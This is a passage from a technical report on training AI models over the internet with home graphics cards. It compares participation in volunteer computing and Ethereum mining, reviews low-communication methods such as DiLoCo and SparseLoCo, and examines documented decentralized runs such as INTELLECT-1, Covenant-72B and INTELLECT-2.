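Graphics processors contributed to this growth. *Einstein@Home Discovery of 24 Pulsars in the Parkes Multi-beam Pulsar Survey* (2013) describes a project with about 150,000 computers working each week, about 13,600 of which contributed a graphics processor. The 700,000 devices Anderson describes contained 560,000 graphics processors.

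Estimates for 2018 differ. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) reports that BOINC had 858,000 active computers but only 22.6 petaFLOPS, while Anderson reports more computing power from fewer devices. His total covers all volunteer projects, so it may include Folding@home, which could explain the higher computing power but not the lower device count.

Anderson thought volunteer computing could soon reach hundreds of exaFLOPS. He multiplied more than 2 billion PCs by 3 trillion operations per second, the peak rate of a then-current model, to get 6,000 exaFLOPS. He then allowed for the hours when machines are available and for the share of people who join after learning about volunteer computing, which the studies he cites put at 5 to 10 percent.

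That estimate was much too high. Most PCs in use were slower than current models, and most owners had never heard of these projects, so the 5 to 10 percent did not apply to them. The 700,000 active devices were 0.035 percent of 2 billion PCs, and they delivered only about 4 percent of the capacity they would have had at 3 trillion operations per second each. Even the Folding@home surge, during widespread attention to the virus, reached only about 1 percent of what Anderson expected.

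SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020, but other BOINC projects continue on a smaller scale. In June 2026, MilkyWay@home's *View breakdown by BOINC version* listed 11,618 active Windows computers. The equivalent page for GPUGRID, which needs graphics processors, listed 1,754 Windows and Linux computers.

### Ethereum mining

Until September 15, 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, called miners, to add blocks of transactions to its shared ledger. To add a block, a miner's computer had to find a number that satisfied a mathematical test, which it could do only by trial and error. The network adjusted the difficulty so that one of them succeeded about every 13 seconds (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). Most miners joined a pool, which combined their guesses and shared the rewards.

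This work suited consumer graphics cards because each guess was independent, so a card could stop at any time without spoiling another card's work. Each card needed only a short description of the current block and sent back only its successful guesses, so miners often connected six or more cards to one cheap computer through slow links. Bitcoin miners use custom chips instead, so Bitcoin's size is evidence of how much people will invest in mining, but not of how many consumer cards they can gather.

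No register of the cards existed, but the difficulty of the contest reveals how many guesses the whole network made per second:

number of cards = guesses per second on the network ÷ guesses per second per card

On May 20, 2021, the network made 643 trillion guesses per second. *Green NFTs* (2022) uses AMD's RX 590 gaming card, which makes 27.31 million guesses per second, as a representative card. The network would have needed 23.5 million of them. *Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (2019) lists mining computers whose cards mostly made 30 to 50 million guesses per second each. At those speeds, the network would have needed 13 to 21 million cards.

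Electricity use gives a second estimate of the number of cards. McDonald calculates that mining peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on May 13, 2022, with a range from 2.3 to 4.6. Subtracting his allowances for cooling, power supplies, other components and grid losses leaves about 2.5 gigawatts for the cards. The median card in his benchmarks drew 109 watts, which implies about 23 million cards. His low and high assumptions give 19 and 25 million.

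The two methods agree fairly well, though both rely on a typical card that may differ from the real average. Both also slightly overstate the number of gaming cards, because some miners used custom chips or cards that Nvidia made for mining. McDonald estimates that the Nvidia mining cards could make 28 trillion guesses per second, about 4 percent of the network's rate in May 2021.

At the average 16-bit rate assumed earlier for gaming cards in 2025, 23 million mining cards would equal about 460,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The mining cards were older and probably slower than those gaming cards.

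People quickly added graphics cards to earn money from mining. Mining used about five times as much power in May 2022 as in March 2020, which suggests that the number of cards rose from between 4 and 5 million to about 23 million. Much of the increase came from purchases. *Green NFTs* reports that after November 2020 a spike in demand caused shortages and raised the average price of an RX 590 from $450 to $850.

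Most of the cards were not in ordinary gaming PCs. In late 2021 McDonald analyzed about 70,000 mining computers a day in one large pool, Nanopool. Single-card computers made up 31 percent of these but provided only 3 percent of the guesses, while computers with around six cards or more provided 74 percent. A six-card machine was built for mining, though it drew about 750 watts and could still run in a spare room. Some buyers operated on a much larger scale. The mining company Hut 8 bought between 20,000 and 60,000 cards in 2021.

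In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, which immediately ended this source of income. Owners could mine other currencies, sell their cards to gamers or rent them out, but the other currencies mined with graphics cards were too small to pay for all of them. It is not clear how many cards went to each use. Few can have moved permanently to volunteer science, since Folding@home had roughly 6,400 graphics processors in October 2025, equal to 0.03 percent of the number of cards that mined Ethereum at its peak.

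### Renting out home cards

Owners of graphics cards can now also earn money by renting them out. Salad pays gamers to run customers' jobs while their PCs are idle, and Vast.ai operates a marketplace where both individuals and data centers offer machines. Home cards suit jobs that fit on one machine, such as generating images or transcribing audio.

Unlike Ethereum, these markets have no public measure of work done, so outsiders depend on the operators' own counts. These can include registered machines that are offline and cards in data centers, so they do not give a reliable share of home cards. At the electricity price assumed earlier, an RTX 4090 costs nearly 7 cents an hour to run, and owners must charge more than that to cover wear or the rest of the PC. Nvidia's license terms against commercial hosting are another obstacle.

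### Participation rates

The table compares the networks with the consumer hardware of the time. The PC count is an assumed 1 billion for 2007 and Anderson's 2 billion for 2018. The gaming card count is 250 million in every year, the middle assumption given earlier.

| Network and date | Machines taking part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SETI@home, February 2007 | 1.3 million computers | 0.13% of PCs |
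| All volunteer projects, December 2018 | 700,000 devices | 0.035% of PCs |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak over three days | 280,000 graphics processors | 0.11% of gaming cards |
| Folding@home, April 2020, 50-day count | about 670,000 graphics processors | 0.27% of gaming cards |
| Folding@home, October 2025 | about 6,400 graphics processors | 0.003% of gaming cards |
| Ethereum, May 2021 | 13 to 24 million cards | 5 to 9% of gaming cards |
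| Ethereum, May 2022 | 19 to 25 million cards | 7 to 10% of gaming cards |

The central estimate of Ethereum's share in May 2022 would be 15 percent with 150 million gaming cards in use and 6 percent with 350 million. In either case, Ethereum's share is at least 20 times Folding@home's peak share.

The gap between Ethereum mining and Folding@home is much smaller for cards that people already had in their PCs. If Nanopool was typical, single-card computers accounted for about 700,000 of the cards mining Ethereum at its peak, close to the highest count for Folding@home. Payment mainly led people to buy cards and build machines for them. Other pools may have attracted more beginners, so the number of single cards could be higher.

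Payment also kept machines running longer. Mining grew for most of the two years before its peak, while Folding@home lost most of its new capacity within a year. Volunteers pay for their own electricity, and the urgency that attracted them in 2020 faded.

### Why these networks did not train large models

A project to train a single model cannot simply recruit the same machines. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) found only a few successful uses of volunteer computing for machine learning. One was MLC@Home, whose volunteers trained many small, separate models.

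Training a single large model requires far more communication than Folding@home does. A Folding@home machine can work for days without contacting the server, while the gaming card in the earlier training example had to send an update after every three seconds of work.

Machines that drop out also cause more trouble in model training than in volunteer computing. If a Folding@home volunteer switches off a PC, the server can send the same work unit to someone else while other simulations continue. In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine needs the combined update before it can take the next step, so one slow or missing machine can delay all the others. These networks are therefore good evidence of how many machines people will contribute, but not of how well those machines could train a model together.

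## Controlled experiments on training with little communication

When home machines train one model together, exchanging updates takes far longer than computing them. Since 2023, researchers have cut the amount of data exchanged by a factor of several hundred with little loss of quality when about eight or fewer groups of machines take part. With dozens or hundreds of groups, the trained model is noticeably worse.

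The main experiments ran on data-center chips, and the researchers mostly calculated the effect of slow links instead of using them. Tests on fast links can still measure a model's quality, which depends on what the machines exchange and how often, but only a test on slow links can show whether the training finishes on time.

### How long one exchange takes

The time for one exchange follows from the size of the model and the speed of the link:

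synchronization time = 2 × number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

The formula includes a factor of two because each node sends its update and receives the combined one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies it to a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each, trained over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange to ten minutes or less would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

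Developers can reduce the total data sent between machines by exchanging parameters less often, using fewer bits for each, or sending only some of them. They can also let the machines compute while the data is in transit.

### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), reduces the number of exchanges. It divides the machines into workers. Each worker is one machine, or a group of machines joined by fast links, and trains a full copy of the model.

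All workers start from the same parameters. Each trains alone for a number of steps on its own part of the data, using a variant of the Adam optimizer, then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The workers average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average as a gradient to update the shared model. This optimizer uses momentum, so each update also carries over part of the previous changes. Every worker then receives the new shared model and the next round begins.

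In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues used eight workers, exchanging updates every 500 steps, to train a 150-million-parameter model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of computing and 500 times as many exchanges. Running eight times as many steps in sequence reached 14.72 but would have taken eight times as long.

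Less frequent exchanges made the model slightly worse, with perplexity 2.9 percent higher at 1,000 steps between exchanges than at 50. The method also worked when each worker's data covered different subjects and when some workers dropped out during training, as home machines would.

Douillard and colleagues counted the exchanges and used the number of steps as a stand-in for time, without slowing down any link. They did not test weak cards because they designed the method for clusters of chips in different places.

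If the RTX 4090 in the earlier example exchanged data only once every 500 steps, it would compute for 25 minutes before each nine-minute exchange and be busy 74 percent of the time instead of 0.6 percent.

Later experiments disagree about whether large models tolerate long intervals. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals do less harm as models grow. But in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), an interval of 1,000 steps had only a small effect on a model with 160 million parameters and made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. Both results can be true if larger models tolerate a few hundred steps well but not a thousand. The original finding about 500 steps comes from models with at most 400 million parameters, so it is weak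 evidence for large ones.

### Spreading out the exchange

DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, and the workers wait while it travels. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- The workers exchange three layers of the model at a time, on a staggered schedule. In a model with 24 layers, this cuts the peak traffic by a factor of eight.
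- They continue training while the data travels, and blend the shared update into their own parameters when it arrives. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss, another measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2 percent.
- They send each number in 4 bits but add up the results in 32 bits. This caused no measurable harm.

Two workers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, exchanging each layer once every 100 steps. The final loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary data-parallel training, and scores on three tests of reading and reasoning were similar. The workers exchanged 11 terabytes over the whole run, about 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes for data-parallel training.

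The experiments trained real models but only simulated the slow links. In the simulation, workers stayed busy 95 percent of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, for models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second, roughly a hundred times as much. This reduction is large enough to let data centers connect over much cheaper lines. The links would still have to be 17 to 83 times as fast as the assumed home upload speed, although a home card computes more slowly than a group of data-center chips and therefore needs less bandwidth.

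DiLoCo also takes more memory, because each worker stores the last shared model and the momentum of the second optimizer. For a 1-billion-parameter model at 32 bits, these add 8 GB to the 16 GB that training already needs, which fills a 24 GB gaming card and leaves no room for intermediate results. The streaming version can keep most of this extra data in the computer's main memory, since it needs only a few layers at a time.

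### Sending only the largest changes

Most of the numbers in an update are small, which suggests leaving them out. When Douillard and colleagues tried this with DiLoCo, quality fell. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, got better results by changing how the workers keep track of what they have not sent. Their method, SparseLoCo, gives each worker a buffer for unsent changes. At every exchange, the worker performs three steps:

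1. buffer = 0.95 × old buffer + new change in the parameters
2. message = the largest values in the buffer, rounded to 2 bits
3. buffer = buffer − message

The third step is called error feedback. A small change that the worker leaves out stays in the buffer, and if later changes point the same way, it grows until the worker sends it. In SparseLoCo, the buffer also replaces DiLoCo's momentum. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the earlier mistake was keeping both, because momentum kept repeating the few large changes that the worker sent.

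They trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight workers, each exchanging every 15 steps:

| Method | Share of values sent | Size of one message | Exchanges | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

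When each worker sent only the largest 3.12 percent of the values, it sent about 900 times less data than in ordinary training, with almost no drop in quality. The choice of values mattered a great deal, and the loss rose to 2.98 when the workers sent a random 3.12 percent instead. Rounding the values to 2 bits did not reduce quality, but rounding them to 1 bit raised the loss to 4.79.

The savings from sparse messages and long intervals do not simply multiply. With 100 steps between exchanges, sending 3.12 percent of the values gave a loss of 2.96, and the best result, 2.82, required sending 25 percent. That is slightly more traffic per step than sending 3.12 percent every 15 steps, so the longer interval saved no traffic and produced a worse model.

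Sarfi and colleagues also tested eight workers on H100 data-center chips over links actually limited to about 300 megabits per second, five times the assumed home upload speed. SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours sooner than DiLoCo did. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they only simulated the links, and found that workers with eight data-center chips each would be busy more than 95 percent of the time at 1 gigabit per second. SparseLoCo has since run over the actual internet, most prominently for the 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B* (2026).

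Applying the formula to Epoch AI's example shows how far each method reduces the obstacle. The table is valid only if the results from small models hold for one with 671 billion parameters, which nobody has tested under these conditions.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Bits sent per parameter | Total time for exchanges at 60 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 1 | 32 | 5,300 years |
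| DiLoCo | 500 | 32 | 11 years |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 100 | 4 | 7 years |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 0.27 | 3 years |

Streaming DiLoCo can do much of its communication while the workers are computing. SparseLoCo's figure applies when a server adds up the messages. If every worker instead downloads every other worker's message, as in the simplest version, the download grows with the number of workers. With 10,000 workers and messages of 17.2 MB, each worker would download about 172 GB per exchange, even for the small model in the experiment.

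### The penalty for many nodes

Training with few exchanges between workers produces a worse model as the number of workers grows. Charles and colleagues measured this with one to eight workers on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, and with up to four workers on two larger models. They used Google's TPUs with 30 steps between exchanges, and modeled the slow links instead of using real ones. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, however many workers shared them.

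With eight workers, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1 percent higher for the model with 2.4 billion parameters. A small rise in loss can still be expensive, because developers need a lot of extra computing to reverse it. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of workers:

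loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To cancel the effect of M workers, N must grow by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or M^0.118. Computing grows with the square of N, because a larger model is also trained on more text. Matching the result of one worker therefore takes M^0.236 times as much computing, or 1.6 times as much with eight workers.

Epoch AI estimates a penalty factor of 1.5 from the same experiments. If every eightfold increase in workers multiplies the penalty by another 1.5, then 10,000 workers (about 8^4.4) have a penalty of 1.5^4.4, or about 6. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. The fitted formula gives nearly 9, while extending the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone in the same way gives about 4.

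None of these figures has much support, because they are extrapolated to 10,000 workers from tests with at most eight. They also depend on the formula used. Charles and colleagues tried four, and the one that best predicted the losses of their 2.4-billion-parameter models has the number of workers in the exponent of N. In that formula the penalty grows exponentially with the number of workers, so it would be enormous at 10,000.

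Adding workers is also likely to cause trouble because the text for a training run is limited, so each worker gets less of it. Suppose a thousand RTX 4090s train a 1-billion-parameter model, each processing 32,768 tokens per step and exchanging updates every 500 steps. Together they process 16.4 billion tokens between exchanges. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would use only 20 billion tokens, so it would end shortly after the first exchange.

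Smaller batches would leave time for more exchanges between workers, but they make each worker's gradients noisier. Charles and colleagues' fit puts the best total batch for 10,000 workers at only 23 times the best batch for one, so each worker would process about 1/440 as much text per step as a lone worker would. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows for a simplified model that splitting the same total batch among more workers adds noise. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the damage to each worker's own optimizer, which estimates its running averages from little data and rescales the gradients before the workers combine them. Averaging afterwards does not fully remove the resulting errors. Better optimizers might therefore reduce the damage.

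Experiments with more than eight workers mostly suggest a larger penalty than the fitted formula predicts. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, each worker did a fixed amount of computing, so going from 16 to 64 workers quadrupled the total, but perplexity stayed almost the same, at 14.91 and 14.96.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with up to 128 workers on a model with 178 million parameters. With 128 workers, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5 percent higher than that of ordinary training, compared with the roughly 6 percent predicted by the fitted formula. Converted as above, a rise of 16.5 percent corresponds to a factor of about 22 in computing, far more than the factor of 6 that Epoch AI suggests for 10,000 workers. IsoLoCo, an improved way of combining the updates, reduced the rise to 9.7 percent, or a factor of 6 to 7. The conversion is rough because the model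 and data differ from those of Charles and colleagues, and the penalty should be smaller for larger models.

Some of the difference may come from tuning. Charles and colleagues searched for the best settings for each number of workers, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *LACCO* (2026) kept most settings constant for a 134-million-parameter model, and DiLoCo's loss rose by 6.9 percent between 2 and 16 workers. The formula predicts a rise of 2.4 percent for an eightfold increase in workers.

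The penalty for using many workers also grows when they exchange data less often. The next table gives the final losses that Sarfi and colleagues measured for their 512-million-parameter model. SparseLoCo's figures are for the best share of values in each case. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69.

| Steps between exchanges | Method | 8 workers | 16 workers | 32 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
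| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

Going from 8 to 32 workers raised DiLoCo's loss by 0.06 when workers synchronized every 15 steps and by 0.18 when they synchronized every 100. Sarfi and colleagues tuned the methods at 15 steps and reused most of those settings at longer intervals, which may exaggerate the losses there. Even so, the combination of many workers and long intervals did worst, and a network of home machines would need both.

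### Models too large for one card

All the methods so far require each worker to hold the whole model. Models too large for a home graphics card need pipeline parallelism, in which several cards form one worker, each holding part of the model and passing activations to the next. In 2023, Ryabinin and colleagues proposed SWARM, which applies pipeline parallelism to machines with slow links. They argue that slow links matter less as models grow, and call this the square-cube law.

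The argument starts from one layer that multiplies its input by a grid of n × n parameters. For each token, the card receives n numbers, performs n² multiplications and n² additions, and passes on n numbers:

operations per number sent = 2n² ÷ n = 2n

Doubling the width n therefore doubles the computing the card does for each number it sends. Douillard and colleagues state the law for a batch of n tokens, where operations grow with n³ and traffic with n², which is why it is called the square-cube law.

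The law follows from arithmetic, but it helps home cards less than it seems to. A layer twice as wide has four times as many parameters, and the card must hold them all. If the card's memory is already full, a wider model cannot give it more work per token, but the card still has to send more activations, so the link becomes a bigger problem.

An RTX 4090 can hold at most 1.5 billion parameters for training, and with that many it could process about 7,300 tokens per second at 40 percent utilization. In the earlier pipeline example, with 7,000 numbers per token, a home connection could upload the activations for about 540 tokens per second. Sending gradients back as well halves that to 270, so the card would be busy less than 4 percent of the time.

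Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, found a way to force the activations of each layer into a small subspace, which reduces their size by up to 100 times, according to Epoch AI. Describing a point in a room takes three coordinates, but one number is enough if the point lies on a known line. Similarly, if the 7,000 numbers for each token always follow a pattern that both cards know, the sender can describe them with about 70. The upload could then carry 27,000 tokens per second, and the RTX 4090's arithmetic would be the limit instead of its connection.

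Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this method, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers' machines. The second is evidence from outside the laboratory, though the volunteers' machines weren't necessarily gaming PCs. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training over the internet with about the same degree of compression. The system runs several chains of machines in parallel and occasionally averages a small part of their parameters while they keep computing.

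Chains also reduce the penalty for using many workers, because it depends on the number of copies of the model rather than the number of machines. A model with 671 billion parameters needs at least 448 cards of 24 GB for one copy, so 10,000 cards would form only 22 workers. By Epoch AI's rule, the penalty would be slightly less than 2 instead of 6. But each chain would depend on hundreds of home machines, and if one switched off, the whole chain would stop unless another machine could take over its layers.

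## Training runs carried out over the internet

Since 2024, several companies have trained language models over ordinary internet connections, the largest with about 73 billion parameters. The two best-documented runs that trained a model from scratch used data-center servers with eight fast Nvidia chips each. Two other runs were open to smaller machines, but it is unclear how much of the computation ran on gaming cards.

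The table summarizes six runs. The FLOP figures for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B are based on six operations per parameter per token. For those three, the test is MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The paper *Covenant-72B* tested all the models in the same way. The test for INTELLECT-2 is AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. A dash marks an unknown figure.

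| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Machines | Link speed (megabits per second) | Share of time computing | Score, beside a centrally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | October to November 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s | 500 to 4,000 | 83 to 96% | 32.7; LLaMA-2-7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | – | – | 24.2; K2 (5.5 × 10^23 FLOP) 65.5 |
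| Pluralis 8B | by 2025 | 8 billion | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 | – | 80 | – | – |
| Pluralis volunteer run | by 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | volunteers' machines | – | – | – |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | – | a central cluster and over 800 other nodes | about 590, for sending out the model | close to 100% for the central cluster | 78.8; QwQ-32B, its starting point, 76.6 |
| Covenant-72B | report of March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 servers with at least 8 B200s | 500 down, 110 up (as stated) | 94.5% | 67.1; K2 (5.5 × 10^23 FLOP) 65.5 |

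### INTELLECT-1 and the cost of distance

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, organized the INTELLECT-1 training run. Thirty companies and individuals supplied servers with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. The 42-day run started with four servers and grew to 14, or 112 H100s, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

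The servers used DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit updates after every 100 steps. Computing those steps took 38 minutes. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia. The servers therefore spent 96, 86 and 83 percent of their time computing, respectively.

Utilization was 41 percent of the chips' nominal rate within the United States and 36 percent worldwide, compared with 43 percent without any exchanges. Meta reached 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training. Long distances therefore wasted little of INTELLECT-1's computing time. This result depends on having servers in which eight chips share a full copy of the model over fast internal links.

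Even connections between data centers were unreliable. Some exchanges took twice as long as the median, and a fast link could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason. Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the links and rearranged the order in which servers passed data to each other.

The model performed about as well as older models trained with similar amounts of computing, or somewhat worse. In Jaghouar and colleagues' own tests, it scored 37.5 on MMLU when the prompt included five worked examples. Meta's original LLaMA-13B, which took about 30 percent more computing to train, scored 46.9, and the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 35.1. The lower scores in the table come from tests without examples.

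Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its general capability index. That is similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained centrally at about the same time with a similar amount of computing. The estimate is only partly independent, because Epoch AI used the developers' test results. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training over the internet, since the models were also trained on different text.

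### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest documented model trained over the internet, by both parameter count and training computation. Covenant AI trained it on Templar, a network that pays contributors through the Bittensor blockchain. Anyone could join without approval, but Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, data-center chips that are each more than twice as fast as an H100. The data structures needed to train one copy of the model take up 1.16 terabytes.

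At most 20 participants contributed to each update, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part at some point in the run. Participation was lower than the developers had planned, so they lengthened the schedule to reach their target of 1.1 trillion tokens. The run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or roughly three months.

In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates using SparseLoCo. The developers therefore report that 94.5 percent of the time was spent computing, but this figure does not measure how fast the chips worked. Judging by the number of tokens processed, each B200 performed about 540 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of its nominal 16-bit rate.

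The developers also state that no participant used more than 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads, but transfers at those speeds would take much longer than the 70 seconds. Each participant sent one value in 64, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, so one message for the whole model was about 2 GB. Uploading it would take 145 seconds, and downloading the messages of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. Participants would then have spent only about 62 percent of their time computing.

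If the limits were really in megabytes per second, and so eight times higher, the exchange would take about a minute and a half, which is much closer to the reported time. Covenant-72B may therefore have relied on faster connections than the stated speeds suggest. Few homes can upload at 110 megabytes per second.

Another published figure for Templar looks wrong. Epoch AI put the network's effective throughput at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in December 2025, but twenty participants each processing 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes perform only about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At Epoch AI's rate, the whole run would have taken six days instead of three months. Unless Templar was doing a lot of other work, Epoch AI's figure is about ten times too high. The network would then have been some 3,500 times slower than a leading AI data center, rather than the 300 times in Epoch AI's comparison.

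Covenant-72B's test results are close to those of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the research group LLM360 trained in one cluster with about 13 percent more computing. Covenant-72B scored higher on three of seven tests and lower on four. Against Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, whose training used about 75 percent more computing, it scored higher on two of the seven.

Covenant-72B trailed K2 on MMLU until a short final phase of training on selected data, including instructions, code and mathematics, raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1 and put it in the lead. After further training at a single site turned both models into chatbots, Covenant-72B was better at following instructions, scoring 64.7 to K2's 45.5 on the IFEval test, but worse at school mathematics problems, scoring 63.9 to K2's 79.0 on GSM8K.

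All these results come from *Covenant-72B*'s own developers, who compared it with models that were no longer near the leading edge in 2026. The tests are still reasonable evidence that training over the internet did not ruin the model, but they cannot show how much it hurt performance, because no one trained the same model on the same data in one place.

### Consilience 40B

The Consilience 40B training run took place on Psyche, a network built by the AI company Nous Research. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company promised that its test network would host "a variety of datacenter and consumer GPUs". That plan does not show which chips trained Consilience.

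Other Nous Research projects appear to have used data center hardware. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* reports that an earlier demonstration used chips such as the H100. The company later used Psyche for the final training of Hermes 4.3, a chatbot built on an existing 36-billion-parameter model. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the machines for that run as "spread out through data centers".

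Consilience did badly on several tests. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7 after training with less than a third of the computing. The gap was much smaller on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Consilience scored 76.1 and LLaMA-2-7B scored 78.7, so Consilience did learn from its training.

The cause of the low scores is unclear. Consilience was trained on different text, its training was unfinished, and its machines sent compressed updates after every step instead of training independently for long periods. Any of these could have lowered the scores. The scores also come from Covenant AI, a competitor, which had to use different test software for this model.

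Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run proved its network could train a large model, and announces that it will train several new models in parallel. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the later models at 4 billion parameters, a tenth of Consilience's size. The run is therefore evidence that a 40-billion-parameter model can be trained over the internet on more than a trillion tokens, but not that the resulting model will be good.

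### Dividing a model among small machines

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B required each participant to hold a full copy of the model. Pluralis Research set out to avoid this. Its founding essay, *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), defines decentralized training as the use of loosely connected groups of consumer-grade machines, and argues that most layers of even large models fit on a consumer card. Long's example is a layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which takes about 2 GB at 16 bits. Training needs about eight times as much memory per parameter, or 16 GB, so the layer would still fit on a 24 GB card with some room for intermediate results. The model has 80 such layers, so one copy would need at least 80 cards if each held one layer.

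Of these runs, Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run had the link speed closest to that of a home connection. *LLMs pretraining* (Mom, 2025), a set of slides by an engineer at Hugging Face, reports that the run worked at 80 megabits per second without slowing the model's learning. That is only a third faster than the home upload speed assumed in this report. The slides do not list the chips, which could have been data-center chips or gaming cards, since a slow link can connect either.

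Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter volunteer run could be better evidence of what home graphics cards can do, because Pluralis did not supply all the machines. It would be the most relevant run if most of the volunteers used their own gaming PCs. But Epoch AI mentions it without giving the hardware or any test results, and the volunteers may not have used home hardware, since the individuals who contributed to INTELLECT-1 brought H100 servers.

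### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

The runs described so far were pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that spread most of the work over many contributors.

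Each step of the run had four parts:

1. Contributors' machines, called workers, downloaded the latest model.
2. The workers generated 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics or programming problems.
3. A program checked the answers.
4. A central cluster adjusted the model to make the more successful attempts at each problem more likely.

Only the central cluster had to compute gradients and have enough memory for training. The workers used the model to generate text, which required no contact with other workers. They could run at different speeds, join late or leave early, because the cluster only needed enough finished attempts from the group.

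The attempts are also small. Even if all 4,096 attempts were 10,000 tokens long, they would total about 160 MB at four bytes per token, split among all the workers. A single worker exchanging 16-bit gradients for the same 32-billion-parameter model would have to send well over 60 GB.

Most of the traffic goes out to the workers, because each one needs the updated model. Sending out the 62 GB model took 14 minutes on average. To avoid waiting, the workers kept generating attempts with a model that was two or more steps old. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, delays of up to four steps did no harm. A home connection that downloads at 100 megabits per second would need 83 minutes to receive the model. The central cluster took about 22 minutes per step, so a worker on that connection would be almost four steps behind before it generated its first attempt.

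INTELLECT-2's workers performed about 4.5 times as many operations as its central cluster, or roughly 80 percent of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share to grow as developers use harder problems, because a model may need many attempts to find one correct answer. The workers also had to generate extra attempts because INTELLECT-2 discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts got the same score. Identical scores don't show which attempts were better, so they couldn't be used for training.

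### Which machines generated the attempts

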